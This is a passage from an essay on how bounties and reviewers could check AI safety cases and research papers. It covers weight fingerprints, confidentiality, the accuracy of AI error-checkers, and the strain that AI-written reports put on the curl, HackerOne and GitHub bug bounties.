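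A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, would help here. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. If the developer registers the fingerprint of the model's weights before the review, the reviewer can confirm that she is testing the same version throughout. The teams that checked *Psychological Science* articles could have used something similar, since some of them suspected that authors had changed their files after publication.

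Confidentiality also reduces the number of people who can look for a flaw. Suppose 1,000 people read a public safety case, and each has a 0.5% chance of spotting a particular mistake. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will spot it 99% of the time. Six vetted experts with a 20% chance each would find it only 74% of the time. But if the mistake is visible only in a secret log, the public can't find it, and the six experts may be the only people who can. A developer could publish the argument and most of the numbers, and give the rest to vetted reviewers.

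Secrecy also makes a verdict harder to trust. ERROR publishes its reasoning, but readers of a confidential review have to take the judge's word for what the evidence showed. A second judge would need the same access to check the decision. The published verdict could list the types of evidence the judges saw and what the developer refused to show them, without revealing the contents.

Software projects often keep a report private until they have fixed the flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty paid only after a project had fixed a vulnerability and published a notice about it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the free file-transfer program curl, wants to publish every report, including the wrong ones, once his team has dealt with it. He gives transparency as the reason in posts collected with *The pressure*.

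AI developers could do the same with a trick for getting past a filter, which stops being dangerous once the filter blocks it. But a model's instructions for making a virus would still be dangerous after the developer fixed the model, so they would have to stay secret permanently. A safety bounty therefore shouldn't depend on publication, or the people who found the most dangerous flaws might never be paid.

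### AI systems that look for errors

If qualified people are scarce, AI systems could do some of the searching. The best system in Litvak's test of 100 planted errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cost about 30 cents a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial review service, cost around $50 a paper and caught only 57 of the errors, though it found some that the others missed. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors, but the general-purpose models from three companies together caught 91.

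*To Err Is Human* describes a two-stage checker in which one copy of GPT-5 looked for mistakes and another tried to remove false alarms. The checker caught 60% of 90 planted errors. For published papers, the study's own authors decided whether the mistakes it flagged were real.

Other tools raise many more false alarms. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that automatically checks papers, including whether their references exist. Another AI model reviewed 379 of the program's leading findings and judged 14% correct, 60% wrong and the rest uncertain. The program was very good at spotting deliberately broken citations and cross-references. Most of its false alarms came from searching databases for references without a standard identifier.

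| Checker | Planted errors caught | Flags on real papers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in Litvak's test | 71 of 100 | Not measured |
| GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* | 60% of 90 | 263 of 316 (83%) |
| *sciwrite-lint* | 67 of 68 | 14% of 379, with 26% uncertain |

These scores aren't directly comparable, because a fake citation is much easier to detect than a flawed proof. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) used language models to insert 713 errors, each of which would invalidate a paper's key claims. A model may detect another model's errors more easily than a researcher's mistakes.

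False alarms are hard to count too, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 papers with 91 known errors and counted every other flag as a false alarm. This penalizes a model for finding a real error missing from the list, although the study's checks of individual cases suggested this was rare.

A flag may be correct but identify only a minor mistake. Human reviewers rated 86 of the GPT-5 checker's 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning they could affect the results or mislead readers. So only 27% of all 316 flags would be relevant to a bounty for consequential errors, although the checker labeled at least one flag substantive in every paper in that sample. Judges could save time by reading only the flags the checker labeled substantive, but they would miss 24 of the 86.

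The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test are a particular concern for safety claims. In one paper, he deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be missing. A developer could similarly make a safety case look stronger by leaving out an unfavourable test. Reviewers who use AI checkers still need access, because the checkers can't find a contradiction between a report and a log they haven't seen. A developer may be unwilling to let a reviewer send confidential logs to a competitor's model, which would make it harder to combine several companies' systems.

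### When finding is cheap and judging is not

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. If a postdoctoral researcher spent ten minutes judging each comment, a single paper would take her eight and a half hours. Her time would cost about $240, nearly 800 times what it cost to generate the comments.

Software bounties have already run into this problem. The curl project's bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports identified a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted poor AI-written reports. Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* reports that volunteers needed half an hour to three hours to reject each false one. At a 5% share, there are 19 false reports for every real one, so volunteers would have spent roughly 10 to 57 hours on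 rejections per vulnerability. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026.

Better AI tools then improved the reports but did not reduce the workload of the people who had to read them. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by April almost all reports involved AI, the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. He no longer paid for reports, and soon afterwards he was spending almost all his working days on them. A good report can take more time than a bad one, because he has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, work out when the flaw appeared and publish a warning.

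In March 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced that the Internet Bug Bounty would take no new submissions, though it promised to pay for reports already under review. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than free software projects could fix them, while Clubic blames a surge in reports that were no better than before. The program had spent 80% of its rewards on discovery and 20% on repairs, and HackerOne said it was reconsidering those incentives.

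From July 2026, GitHub reserved its largest bug bounties for a new invitation-only tier. It cut the public reward for a critical flaw to $10,000, from a range of $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Members of the new tier can still earn $30,000 or more. Researchers can qualify for it with one critical finding, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public program get up to four reports to prove themselves. GitHub (2026) introduced this limit to reduce low-effort and AI-generated submissions.

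These changes don't contradict the results of Google's reward increase. Wang and colleagues counted confirmed bugs but not the hours Google's staff spent rejecting other reports, and most reports led to no bug. Suppose a safety bounty receives 50 reports a week and its judges can assess 20. If a higher reward brings in 100, the judges will still assess 20, and the queue will grow by 80 a week instead of 30. The organizers would get more from spending that money on judges.

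They could also ask for a deposit and return it if the report proves correct. With a $50 deposit and a $500 reward, someone whose report has a 5% chance of being right would lose $22.50 on average, while a 50% chance would bring an average gain of $225. Reporters would break even at about a 9% chance, so a deposit would discourage them from submitting unchecked AI output. Stenberg has resisted charging for reports because international payments are complicated and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

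Favouring people with a good record has a similar drawback. Herndon was a student with no such record when he found the mistake in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. He could still have submitted it under GitHub's limit of four reports, but not to an invitation-only bounty.
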